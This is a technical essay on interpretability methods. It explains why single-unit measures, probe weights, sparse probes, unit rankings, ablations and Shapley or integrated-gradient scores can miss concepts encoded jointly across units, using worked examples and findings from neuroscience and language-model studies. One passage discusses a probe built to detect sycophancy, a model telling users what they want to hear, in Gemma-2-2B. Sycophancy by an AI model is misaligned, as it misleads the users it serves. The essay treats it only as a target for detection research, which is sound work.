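A second unit with the same response as the first adds almost nothing, because the two share both their signal and their noise. An untuned unit helps much more, and a unit with the opposite response helps even more. Having no tuning is therefore an advantage only over having similar tuning.

In *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) studied neurons that monkeys use to remember a location. They searched for small groups from which a linear decoder could read the location almost as well as from the largest groups. The best small groups often included neurons that were poorly selective for the location on their own but improved decoding through their correlations with the others. Correlations could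 also make decoding worse, depending on the size of the group and the preferred locations of its neurons.

In *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons*, Daume, Kamiński and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in 36 neurosurgical patients while they held one or three pictures in memory. Each picture belonged to one of five categories, such as animals. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, some neurons responded to a picture's category. Some fired in step with a particular interaction between slow and fast brain rhythms, and the researchers called these PAC neurons, after phase–amplitude coupling. Some neurons belonged to both groups.

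While patients looked at the pictures, a decoder identified the category with 73 per cent accuracy from the category neurons. Its accuracy from PAC neurons that were not also category neurons was 26 per cent, which was not significantly better than the 20 per cent expected by chance. During the memory period, however, adding single PAC neurons to a group of recorded neurons made the category easier to decode. When Daume and colleagues shuffled trials of the same kind to break up the variation that the neurons shared, adding PAC neurons no longer made a significant difference. Removing the PAC neurons likewise reduced accuracy only when this shared variation was intact, whereas removing other neurons reduced accuracy with or without it.

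Daume and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. They treat the neurons' activity as a point with one coordinate per neuron. A change of category moves the point in one direction, and the shared variation moves it back and forth along another. A decoder can ignore the variation more easily when the angle between these directions is larger. In the two-unit example the angle is 45 degrees, because the concept changes only h₁ while n changes both units equally. In the patients' neurons it was about 69 degrees, and it shrank when shuffling removed the shared variation.

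The patients' data do not match the construction perfectly. The 26 per cent accuracy was not significant, but it is compatible with the PAC neurons themselves carrying a little information. In the amygdala, which Daume and colleagues also recorded, PAC neurons improved decoding even after shuffling, so they must have carried some information of their own. But weak tuning does not easily explain the hippocampal result, because shuffling would have left that tuning in place. The shared variation was also stronger when patients answered quickly than when they answered slowly, which suggests but does not prove that the brain benefits from it too.

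### Pooling

Units that each predict a concept weakly can also predict it well together without interacting. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. Each unit's activation averages 0.1 when the concept is present and −0.1 when it is absent, and varies around that average independently of the other units, with a standard deviation of 1. One unit predicts the concept with 54 per cent accuracy, the same as unit 1 in the cancellation example. Averaging n units leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n.

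| Units averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62.4 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.9 |

Here each unit adds a small, fixed amount of evidence that one can describe without mentioning the other units, and the units are independent given the concept. Each carries about 0.007 bits, and ten together carry 0.069 bits, almost exactly ten times as much. The information cannot keep adding up at this rate, since 1,000 units would then carry 7 bits about a concept whose entropy is only 1 bit. The balance defined earlier is therefore strongly negative for the whole layer, even though the units are not copies of one another, because each added unit leaves less to learn about the concept.

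Guyon and Elisseeff make the same point about variables that look redundant. They drew two classes of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two variables had the same average within each class, and each varied independently with a standard deviation of 1. Using both variables separated the classes better than using one, because averaging reduced the noise. They then changed how the variables varied together within a class, while keeping each variable's distribution effectively the same. The accuracies below, for the best linear classifier, follow from the distances and standard deviations in their examples.

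| How the variables vary within a class | Either variable alone (%) | Both variables (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 84 | 84 |
| Independently | 84 | 92 |
| In opposition | 84 | Nearly 100 |

When the variables vary together, the second adds almost nothing. When they vary in opposition, adding them removes nearly all the noise, as subtraction did in the cancellation example. Scoring each variable separately cannot distinguish these cases. Similarly, if each unit in a layer predicts a concept with 54 per cent accuracy and a probe on the layer is nearly perfect, a researcher cannot yet tell whether the units contribute separately. Breaking up the shared variation, as Daume and colleagues did, would help to tell, because it would destroy cancellation but leave pooling intact.

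Pooling also helps less than the table suggests if units share noise. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* explains, in a discussion of decoding from brain recordings, that noise shared by many neurons does not average out. Suppose that 1 per cent of each unit's variance comes from a source common to all 1,000 units. Any two units then have a correlation of only 0.01 given the concept, which a researcher could easily dismiss as negligible. But averaging all 1,000 units now gives an accuracy of only 83 per cent, and no number of units would give more than 84 per cent.

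The same units would avoid this ceiling if half of them had a higher average when the concept was absent. A probe could then subtract one half of the layer from the other. The shared noise would cancel, the independent noise would still average out, and accuracy would return to 99.9 per cent. Pooling and cancellation can therefore operate in the same layer, with each unit contributing some evidence of its own and helping to remove noise from the rest.

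Neuroscientists recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Single neurons give unreliable estimates of what an animal sees, but from the population's combined activity they could distinguish stimuli whose orientations differed by only about 0.35 degrees. Variation shared between neurons therefore did not prevent precise decoding, though the result does not show how much of the precision came from averaging and how much from cancellation.

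Researchers often plot a decoder's accuracy against the number of neurons it reads. Accuracy can rise gradually even when the code is purely local, so a gradual rise does not show that the decoder is pooling information from many neurons. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* gives the example of a population of 50 neurons in which one is informative and the other 49 produce only noise. If researchers choose neurons at random and average the results over many choices, accuracy still rises gradually, because a larger group is more likely to include the informative neuron. If that neuron alone allowed perfect decoding, average accuracy would be 60 per cent with 10 neurons, 75 per cent with 25 and 100 per cent with all 50.

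The article also recommends ranking the neurons and plotting each one's contribution. This would expose the single informative neuron, but ranking neurons by their separate performance would still miss those that help only in combination. Neuroscientists studying attention in the prefrontal cortex compared two ways of assembling a group of neurons: choosing those that performed best individually, or adding neurons one by one according to how much each improved the group. The second method achieved similar accuracy with fewer neurons. Even this method can fail on a pure parity code, because adding the first unit of an XOR pair does not improve accuracy.

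### Combinations of units in artificial networks

Researchers have also found that, in artificial networks, combinations of units often represent concepts better than single units do. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, examined image-recognition networks, in which a unit is usually a filter that applies the same weights at every position in an image. Earlier researchers had matched individual filters with concepts, largely by looking at the images that activated each filter most strongly. Fong and Vedaldi argued that this favours filters that are easy to interpret. They instead learned a weighted combination of filters for each concept and compared it with single filters. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped to encode more than one concept.

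When a combination of filters predicts a concept better than any single filter, that does not by itself show what each filter was detecting. Several filters might each have detected the concept imperfectly, so that combining them pooled their evidence. Some might instead have responded to things outside the concept, so that giving them negative weights cancelled false alarms. *Net2Vec* was important mainly because it showed that the best-matching filter is often a poor summary of the information a layer holds about a concept.

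In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted linear probes to small numbers of neurons in language models and varied the number. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to a general property of the context, such as the language of a passage. In the early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated sequences of words. A few of these neurons together could identify a compound like "social security" much better than any one alone.

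A small combination of neurons can be much more specific than its members. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally common word pairs, each neuron responds to "social security" and to 49 other pairs chosen at random. When one neuron is active, the chance that the text contains "social security" is only 2 per cent. On average, two given neurons would both respond to only 2.4 of the other 999 pairs, and three would all respond to 0.12, so three active neurons would usually leave "social security" as the only possibility. The bits of an ASCII code identify a capital letter in the same way, with each bit narrowing the candidates.

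Each of these neurons carries some information on its own, unlike a unit in a parity code. When one is active, the probability of "social security" rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent, which an adequate test of mutual information would detect. But a researcher who looked at only one of these neurons would see a confusing mixture of unrelated phrases, and a probe restricted to it would raise mostly false alarms. The information becomes precise only when a later layer or a probe combines several neurons.

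Arora and colleagues found a small set of neurons for subject-verb agreement, but the size of such a set doesn't show how its neurons work together. Ten neurons could each supply part of the evidence, correct one another's false positives, or cancel out variation they share. Each possibility has different consequences for someone who wants to monitor only one of them.

### Whether linear codes avoid the problem

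Parity may be an artificial example, because it is the standard case of a code that a weighted sum cannot read. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations below it, so training should favour codes that such sums can read.

Suppose a network must output the XOR of two on-off inputs, x₁ and x₂. It can do so with two hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The first is on only when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, and the second only in the reverse case, so the output layer can add their activations to get the answer. If all four input combinations are equally likely, neither input alone gives any information about the answer, but each hidden unit gives 0.311 bits, because the XOR is always 1 when the unit is on. The hidden units that let the output layer compute XOR by addition are therefore also informative individually.

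But this pressure applies only to information that later layers use. Researchers choose which concepts to probe for, and a network may not use some of them. Training would then not push the network to convert those concepts from parity into a form that a weighted sum can read. A network might also hold a concept as parity in an early layer and convert it later, so a linear probe would fail on the early layer and succeed on the later one.

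More importantly, the objection does not affect noise cancellation. A weighted sum can recover c exactly from the pair h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, but neither unit predicts c well alone. Such a pair can come from a purely local code, in which one unit's activation is c and another's is n, by adding the second unit to the first. A later layer that used c can subtract n, so the network's output stays the same. A linear probe can read the concept as easily as before, but the unit that used to encode it clearly now predicts it correctly only 54 per cent of the time. A preference for linearly readable codes therefore gives no reason to expect one arrangement over the other.

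A preference for robust codes might make extreme cancellation unlikely. When the unwanted variation is ten times the size of the signal, the two units must match very closely to cancel it, and small mismatches greatly reduce accuracy. Milder cancellation doesn't require such a close match, and it has many opportunities to occur among filters and neurons that respond to several concepts at once.

Results from the 2003 competition suggest that variables that are informative alone are common in practice. Apart from Madelon, its datasets came from mass spectrometry, text classification, drug discovery and handwriting recognition. Guyon and colleagues report that scoring each variable separately with a simple correlation coefficient proved very effective, and that some of the top entries used no more elaborate method to select variables. However, those variables were measurements of the outside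 world, whereas a hidden layer's units are products of training. The correlation filter also kept more variables than it needed, because it did not account for overlap between them.

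## What a probe's accuracy and weights show about single units

A linear probe gives a researcher one accuracy for the whole layer and one weight for each unit. Rotating the layer's axes leaves the accuracy unchanged, and so does a much larger family of changes. Let M be any invertible matrix, and replace the activations h with h′ = Mh, so that each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. A probe on the old layer with weights w and constant b has a counterpart on the new layer with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and the same constant:

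w′·h′ + b = wᵀM⁻¹Mh + b = w·h + b.

The two probes give every input the same score. Because M is invertible, every probe on the new layer also has a counterpart on the old one, so the best accuracy a linear probe can reach is the same on both layers. Training that penalises large weights can make the trained probes differ in accuracy, since the counterpart may need larger weights.

Mixing can therefore make a concept hard to read from any single unit, as in the cancellation pair (h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n), or concentrate it in one unit, without changing the probe's accuracy. For any layer with a good linear probe, using the probe's weights w as the first row of M concentrates the concept in the first unit of the new layer. That unit equals w·h, so it alone predicts the concept as well as the probe does.

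MLP neurons form a privileged basis, so a trained layer differs from an arbitrary mixture of its units, but a probe's accuracy does not reveal the difference. Gurnee and colleagues argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a privileged basis makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful, and Arora and colleagues suggest that it explains the difference they found between MLP activations and MLP outputs. M mixes the activations after the nonlinearity, and ReLU units could not in general produce the result, which may include negative numbers. Someone who knows the architecture can therefore tell the original layer from the mixture. The probe's accuracy is the same for both, so it cannot be the evidence that distinguishes them. A privileged basis also does not guarantee that each neuron responds to only one concept, since the neurons that respond to "social security" and to many unrelated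 phrases are MLP neurons.

### Weights and patterns

Unlike accuracy, weights belong to particular units. In the cancellation pair, the ideal weights are (1, −1), but the units' covariances with c are (1, 0). The probe uses unit 2 only to remove n. A researcher who treated weight size as a measure of information would wrongly conclude that both units encode the concept equally.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) open *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* with the same pair. Their units are channels of a brain recording, and n could be a heartbeat that swamps the signal in one channel and appears alone in the other. In their next example, two classes have average activity of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Channel 2 alone is uninformative because it has the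 same distribution in both classes, but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of channel 1. This weight is useful because using both channels raises accuracy from 93 to 99 per cent.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a probe's weights, which they call a filter, from a pattern. A filter gives the recipe for estimating the concept from the activations, s = w·h. A pattern describes how the activations vary with that estimate, h = as + ε, where ε is variation uncorrelated with s. If the weights of several probes form the columns of a matrix W, the corresponding patterns are the columns of

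A = Σ_h W Σ_s⁻¹,

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ_s is that of the probes' outputs. With a single probe, a unit's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the cancellation pair, c has a variance of 1 and n has a variance of 100, so

Σ_h w = (101 − 100, 100 − 100) = (1, 0).

The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). Weights and patterns are proportional when the units are uncorrelated and equally variable, but Haufe and colleagues consider uncorrelated channels very rare in real brain data.

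One test of the formula for converting weights into patterns used simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square, with 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent noise. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to at least 0.96. The weights were also reliably large in one corner of the square that contained the distractor but none of the signal.

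A pattern still doesn't show how well a unit predicts the concept. Unit 1 in the cancellation pair has an entry of 1, the same as if it held c without noise. A unit that tracks some other property will also have a nonzero entry if that property is correlated with the concept. For a concept with two equally common values, the pattern of a least-squares probe is proportional to the difference between each unit's averages for the two values, which can be calculated without a probe. Converting weights to patterns removes the misleading part of the weights by going back to examining one unit at a time.

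Researchers still interpret probe weights directly. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a probe that detects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probe reads features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large learned set. Most of the probe's weights are close to zero, and the paper treats the features with large weights as signs of sycophancy. But a feature could also get a large weight because it cancels another feature's response to something other than sycophancy. The paper found no outlying weights in a probe on the raw residual stream, but individual coordinates there could still be informative, because a probe that pools many units also has no outliers.

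A probe does not always give large weights to uninformative units. In partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, uninformative channels were unlikely to receive high weights in most conditions. Researchers can reasonably use large weights to choose which units to examine, but they still need to examine them.

### How penalties divide weight between correlated units

When two units duplicate each other, the data do not determine their individual weights. If h₁ = h₂ = c, any two weights that add up to 1 give c exactly, including (1, 0), (½, ½) and (1000, −999). In practice, the penalty that researchers add during training to keep weights small determines which weights the probe ends up with. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and a lasso penalty to the sum of their absolute values. The table shows the weights that a very light penalty of each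 kind produces when h₁ = c and unit 2 is a slightly larger or smaller copy of unit 1.

| Unit 2's activation | Ridge weights (units 1 and 2) | Lasso weights (units 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01c | 0.495 and 0.500 | 0 and 0.990 |
| 0.99c | 0.505 and 0.500 | 1 and 0 |

Ridge splits the weight almost evenly between the two units. Lasso gives all of it to the unit with the slightly larger activation, so changing one unit's scale by 2 per cent moves all the weight to the other. Ridge's split can also mislead. Suppose two properties matter equally to the prediction, and ten identical units carry one while a single unit carries the other. Ridge then gives each of the ten only about a tenth of the single unit's weight.

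Neither a lasso nor a ridge penalty reveals the uninformative unit in the cancellation pair. If training minimises half the average squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), the lasso weights are 1 − 2λ and −1 + 2.01λ. They shrink at almost the same rate, so unit 2's weight does not reach zero until unit 1's has fallen to 0.005. A ridge penalty can make unit 2's weight half the size of unit 1's, but by then the probe's accuracy has dropped from 100 to 58 per cent. Haufe and colleagues point out that, in general, a signal may be present in many channels when the probe extracting it has few non-zero weights, or in only one when the probe has many.

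*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in a language model. An earlier report had claimed that a tiny set of neurons distinguishes a model's false answers from its correct ones. Cavus and colleagues trained lasso probes on measurements from all 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, using three sets of questions. The earlier detection result held up. On biomedical questions, a probe that used only eight neurons had an AUROC of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

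The identity of the neurons was much less certain. Of the 22 that the lasso probes selected across the three sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. Retraining on resampled trivia questions changed the selection so much that two sets of ten neurons would typically share about six. When Cavus and colleagues ranked neurons by ridge weights instead, at most a quarter of the lasso selection ranked at the top. The probe for general web questions shared no neurons with the probe for biomedical questions, yet it had an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical set.

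Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are predictive but not uniquely located. Lasso would produce results like theirs if it were choosing among near-copies. However, a correlation above 0.7 does not prove that one neuron could replace another. The two units in the cancellation pair are even more strongly correlated, yet neither can replace the other. Cavus and colleagues also tested only two closely related models.

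### Three ways to rank units

If weights are unreliable, researchers could instead search for the set of units that best predicts the concept, but a layer has too many subsets to test them all. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the layer's size. Many probes must also be retrained for each set, and *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) gives this as the reason an exact search is infeasible. Researchers therefore usually rank the units and take the top k.

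Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, rank units by the absolute weights of a linear probe. They train the probe with an elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge penalties, so that it can find both isolated units and correlated groups. For each label, they select the units with the largest weights until these make up a chosen share of the total absolute weight, then raise the share step by step to extend the ranking. The penalties affect the order of the units, but accuracy is little help in choosing the penalty strengths. On an English part-of-speech task, accuracy was 94.0 per cent without penalties and 93.4 per cent with the ones they chose, and many other settings gave accuracies in between.

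A heavier lasso penalty would make any property look more concentrated, so claims about how concentrated a concept is can depend on the penalty chosen. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), for example, reported in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* that word structure occupies fewer neurons than syntax, and that the language model XLNet localises properties more than BERT does.

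Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add units one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the probe's predictions on held-out data. Picking 50 of 768 units this way with a neural probe would require training about 38,400 probes. They train their Gaussian probe only once. It models the layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution, with a separate mean and covariance matrix for each value of the concept. To get the distribution for any subset of units, they keep only the entries for those units in each mean and covariance matrix. Separate covariances also allow the boundary between two values to curve, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always flat.

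Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. If q(z) is the vector of average activations for inputs where the concept has value z, the scores are

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|,

summed over pairs of values. With two values, a unit's rank depends simply on the difference between its two averages.

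The table shows the results of the three methods for the cancellation pair and for a two-unit parity code. For the Gaussian method, it gives the information each unit would add when its turn comes, assuming ample data and no other units in the layer.

| Ranking method | Cancellation pair (units 1 and 2) | Parity pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe weights | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe | 0.007 bits, then 0.993 | 0 bits, then 1 |
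| Difference of class means | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Ranking units by their weights identifies both members of the cancellation pair but wrongly suggests that they play the same role. For the parity pair, the ranking does not distinguish the two units from dead ones.

Ranking units by the difference between their class means puts unit 2 at the bottom of the layer, because by itself it has no relation to the concept. Anyone who keeps only the top units therefore loses information needed to predict the concept. The ranking also doesn't account for how much each unit varies within a class. Unit 1's class means differ by 2, so it ranks above a unit whose means differ by 1, even if the second unit varies so little that it predicts the concept almost perfectly.

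The Gaussian probe can decode both pairs, but a search that adds one unit at a time can miss them. Suppose the layer also contains 50 units that vary independently and each predict the concept with 60 per cent accuracy. At every step, adding another of these units helps more than adding unit 1 of the cancellation pair, and unit 2 is useless until unit 1 is in the set. A researcher who stops at 50 units, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did, gets 96 per cent accuracy and misses the two units that together give 100 per cent. The parity pair is even harder to find, because neither unit helps on its own.

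The Gaussian probe fails on a three-unit parity code even when it uses all three units. Each unit has the same average whether the concept is present or absent, and each pair of units has a covariance of zero in both cases. The probe therefore fits the same normal distribution to both cases and can only guess.

Recent measurements partly support the assumption that activations are normally distributed. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, examined hidden-state coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B, one concept at a time. On four of five datasets, more than 99 per cent of the coordinates were close to normal by their test, and on the fifth 91 per cent were. But they tested each coordinate separately, which does not show that the coordinates are jointly normal. For example, three units can each be exactly normal whether a concept is present or absent, and pairwise uncorrelated,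 while the sign of their product shows whether the concept is present. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues themselves show two dimensions of fastText, an older set of word vectors, that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but are not jointly normal, and their probe did not favour that pair.

### Good probes with bad rankings

Researchers often judged a ranking by giving its top k units to the probe that had produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They separated the two by giving a linear and a Gaussian classifier the same rankings: the three above, their reverses, and a random order. They repeated the test on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

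In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat a random order and a random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes won in this way. Its selectivity was lower than the linear classifier's once both had enough units, which suggests that it was memorising words, and memorising helps particularly with parts of speech. In other cases the linear classifier won, because the activations were far from normally distributed and the Gaussian classifier's accuracy fell as it received more units, occasionally below the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

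The rankings had some value, since the same classifier usually did better with units from the top of a ranking than with units from the bottom. With small sets of units, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian method's ranking than its own, so a probe does not always produce the best ranking for itself. With larger sets, its own ranking was better. Probeless usually did worse than both, although it did best when Antverg and Belinkov altered units to see which ones the model used.

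Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, show how weak accuracy is as a test of a ranking. They averaged the accuracy of linear classifiers over parts of speech and over the layers of BERT:

| Units chosen by | 30 units (%) | 100 units (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 95 | 98 |
| Lasso weights | 93 | 96 |
| Difference of class means | 92 | 96 |
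| Random choice | 81 | 92 |

A probe using 100 randomly chosen units was as accurate as one using the 30 units ranked highest by class means. Because nobody knows the correct ranking, Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods by how much their rankings agreed. The best-performing methods shared more than 60 per cent of their top neurons. Probeless agreed most with the other methods, and the Gaussian method least.

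Agreement between methods is some evidence that a ranking is not an accident of one method, but methods that miss the same thing will also agree. Only the Gaussian method can respond to a difference in how two units vary together. The other five score units either separately or by their weights in a linear probe, so they would all overlook a parity pair. The Gaussian method's low agreement with the others could mean that it found joint codes they missed or that it modelled the activations badly, and voting cannot show which.

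A unit can also rank highly for one concept without being specific to it. Haider and colleagues selected the 30 per cent of GPT-2's units that activated most strongly on positive film reviews, then did the same for negative reviews. The two selections overlapped by more than 60 per cent, whereas random selections of that size would overlap by 30 per cent. Part of this overlap probably comes from the ranking method, since a unit that is strongly active on all reviews will rank highly for both.

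### Probes restricted to a few units

Restricting the probe tests more directly whether a few units are enough. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. Unlike an ordinary probe's accuracy, its accuracy depends on the layer's axes. If one unit holds c and another holds n, a 1-sparse probe is always right. After mixing turns them into the cancellation pair, a 1-sparse probe is right only 54 per cent of the time, and full accuracy requires k = 2.

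Gurnee and colleagues use two ways to choose the k neurons. For small k, they use an optimisation algorithm that can prove that no other choice fits the training data better. For larger k, they train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer neurons each time. This largely avoids the confusion between a good probe and a good ranking. To save time, however, they first keep only the neurons whose class means differ most, so the proof of optimality applies only to those neurons. This filter would tend to remove unit 2 of the cancellation pair. No value of k helps with a pure parity code, because the probe is still linear.

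A successful 1-sparse probe shows that one neuron is informative on its own, at least on the examples in the dataset, but not what the neuron responds to elsewhere. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' cases, a single neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section headings. Random samples of other text contained too few headings to affect the score. A successful probe also doesn't show that the neuron is the only informative one, since a probe fitted to use as few neurons as possible leaves out any that duplicate the same information.

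A 1-sparse probe's failure is harder to interpret when a probe with a larger k succeeds. The concept may be spread over neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. It may also be a union of narrower concepts, such as different kinds of athlete, with separate neurons responding to each. Or it may be an intersection, such as "living female footballer", with separate neurons responding to being alive, being female and playing football. Gurnee and colleagues note that checking which neurons are active together can identify a union but not an intersection. Pooling and noise cancellation would also produce the same rise in accuracy.

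Researchers now use sparse probes mostly to evaluate the learned features of SAEs and similar methods, and they still select features in the simplest way, by the difference between class means. *AbsTopK* (2025) does this in 35 classification tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects the top one or five features this way, but first divides each feature by its average size when active, which reduces the problem of scale. Both methods can still miss a feature that is useful only for cancelling noise in another.

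Comparisons between probes on SAE features and ordinary probes also need care. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a 2025 study of Gemma-2-9B in which the SAE probes seemed to do better when they combined information from many tokens. This advantage shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

Even when a probe can decode a concept, no single learned feature may encode it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network trained on neutrino detector data. A linear probe on all 256 dimensions of the network's representation predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature met the paper's criteria for that task. The information could be spread over several features, or the SAE could have lost part of it when it encoded the activations.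 A probe trained on all the SAE's features together would help distinguish these explanations, because it should do well only if the features retain the information.

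## What removing or scoring one unit at a time misses

Neither a probe's accuracy nor its weights can show which units the network uses. To find out, researchers change a unit's activation and measure how the network's output changes, or calculate a score that estimates the change. Most of these methods evaluate one unit at a time, so they can miss units that matter only in combination, just as single-unit measures of information miss joint encoding.

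### Ablation and attribution scores

Let f(h) be one output of the network, written as a function of the activations h in the layer under study. In a language model it might be the logit of a particular next word, which is the model's raw score for that word before it converts scores to probabilities. Single-unit ablation replaces the activation of unit i with a baseline bᵢ and leaves the rest of the layer alone. The unit's ablation effect is

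f(h) − f(h with hᵢ = bᵢ).

The baseline is usually zero or the unit's average activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the choice made little difference for circuits, sets of components that together perform a task. Accuracy losses under the two baselines had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The choice can matter much more for a single unit. If a unit's activation is 5 on every input, replacing it with its average changes nothing, while replacing it with zero may ruin the output, even though a constant carries no information about any concept.

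Ablating units one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each unit. Gradients take less computation, because a single backward pass gives the rate ∂f/∂hᵢ at which the output f responds to a small change in each unit's activation hᵢ. The product hᵢ·∂f/∂hᵢ estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero, on the assumption that this rate stays constant as hᵢ goes to zero. The estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose f is the logistic function of 20(h₁ + h₂) − 30, which is close to 0 when that expression is very negative and close to 1 when it is large. If both units have an activation of 1, the output is almost exactly 1 and the estimate for each unit is 0.0009. Yet setting either unit to zero reduces the output to almost 0.

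Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ(b + t(h − b)) dt.

In the example, each unit now scores about 0.5. The units' scores always add up to f(h) − f(b), the change in output from the baseline to the actual activations.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up the same total in another way. Starting from the baseline, one switches the units to their actual activations one after another and notes how much the output changes when unit i's turn comes. The Shapley value of unit i is the average of this change over all possible orders. Two units have only two orders, so

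φ₁ = ½[f(10) − f(00)] + ½[f(11) − f(01)],

where f(10) is the output when unit 1 has its actual activation and unit 2 is at its baseline. An exact calculation for n units needs the outputs for all 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers usually sample a limited number of orders.

### What the scores hide in OR, AND and XOR

Suppose two units are both on, the baseline for each is off, and the output is one of four functions of their activations. OR outputs 1 when at least one unit is on, AND when both are on, and XOR when exactly one is on. The fourth function is the average of the two activations.

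| Output | Effect of ablating one unit | Effect of adding one unit to the baseline | Shapley value of each unit | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With OR, when both units are on, ablating either one has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although removing both turns the output off. With XOR, when both units are on, ablating one turns the output on, so the effect is −1. When only that unit is on, ablating it turns the output off, so the effect is 1. When it is off, ablating it does nothing. The signed effect therefore averages zero over the four possible inputs, even though the output always depends on the unit.

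Shapley values give each unit 1/2 for OR, AND and the average, because the two values must add up to f(11) − f(00), which is 1 in all three cases, and interchangeable units receive equal shares. Integrated gradients give the same values as long as the network treats the two activations symmetrically. A unit's share therefore cannot show whether the unit was enough by itself (OR), was necessary (AND), or supplied half of the output (the average).

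The last column of the table gives the interaction term,

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00).

The interaction term equals the effect of ablating a unit minus the effect of adding that unit to the baseline. For on-off units, it is zero exactly when the units have independent effects, the fifth sense of "independently" defined earlier. Subtracting it from the sum of the two ablation effects gives the effect of removing both units. For OR this gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and for XOR it gives −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. The term alone does not identify the gate, because it is negative for both OR and XOR, but together with the intact output and the two ablation effects, it determines all four outputs.

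Joint ablations are easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes removing learned features, in pairs and in threes, from a model of single-cell biology. The combined effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs, and 0.59 for threes from the same biological pathway. The paper interprets these ratios as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates requiring several features at once. But ratios below 1 cannot rule out such gates. An AND gate with two inputs gives a ratio of 0.5, because removing either unit already removes the whole output. Two units that can substitute for each other give a ratio above 1, because removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.

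The interaction term also depends on how one measures the output. Suppose the log-odds of a word are −2 + 4h₁ + 4h₂, where each unit is 1 when active and 0 when removed. Each active unit adds 4 to the log-odds whether or not the other is active, so the interaction is zero. But removing one of two active units lowers the word's probability by 12 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 88, which looks like strong redundancy.

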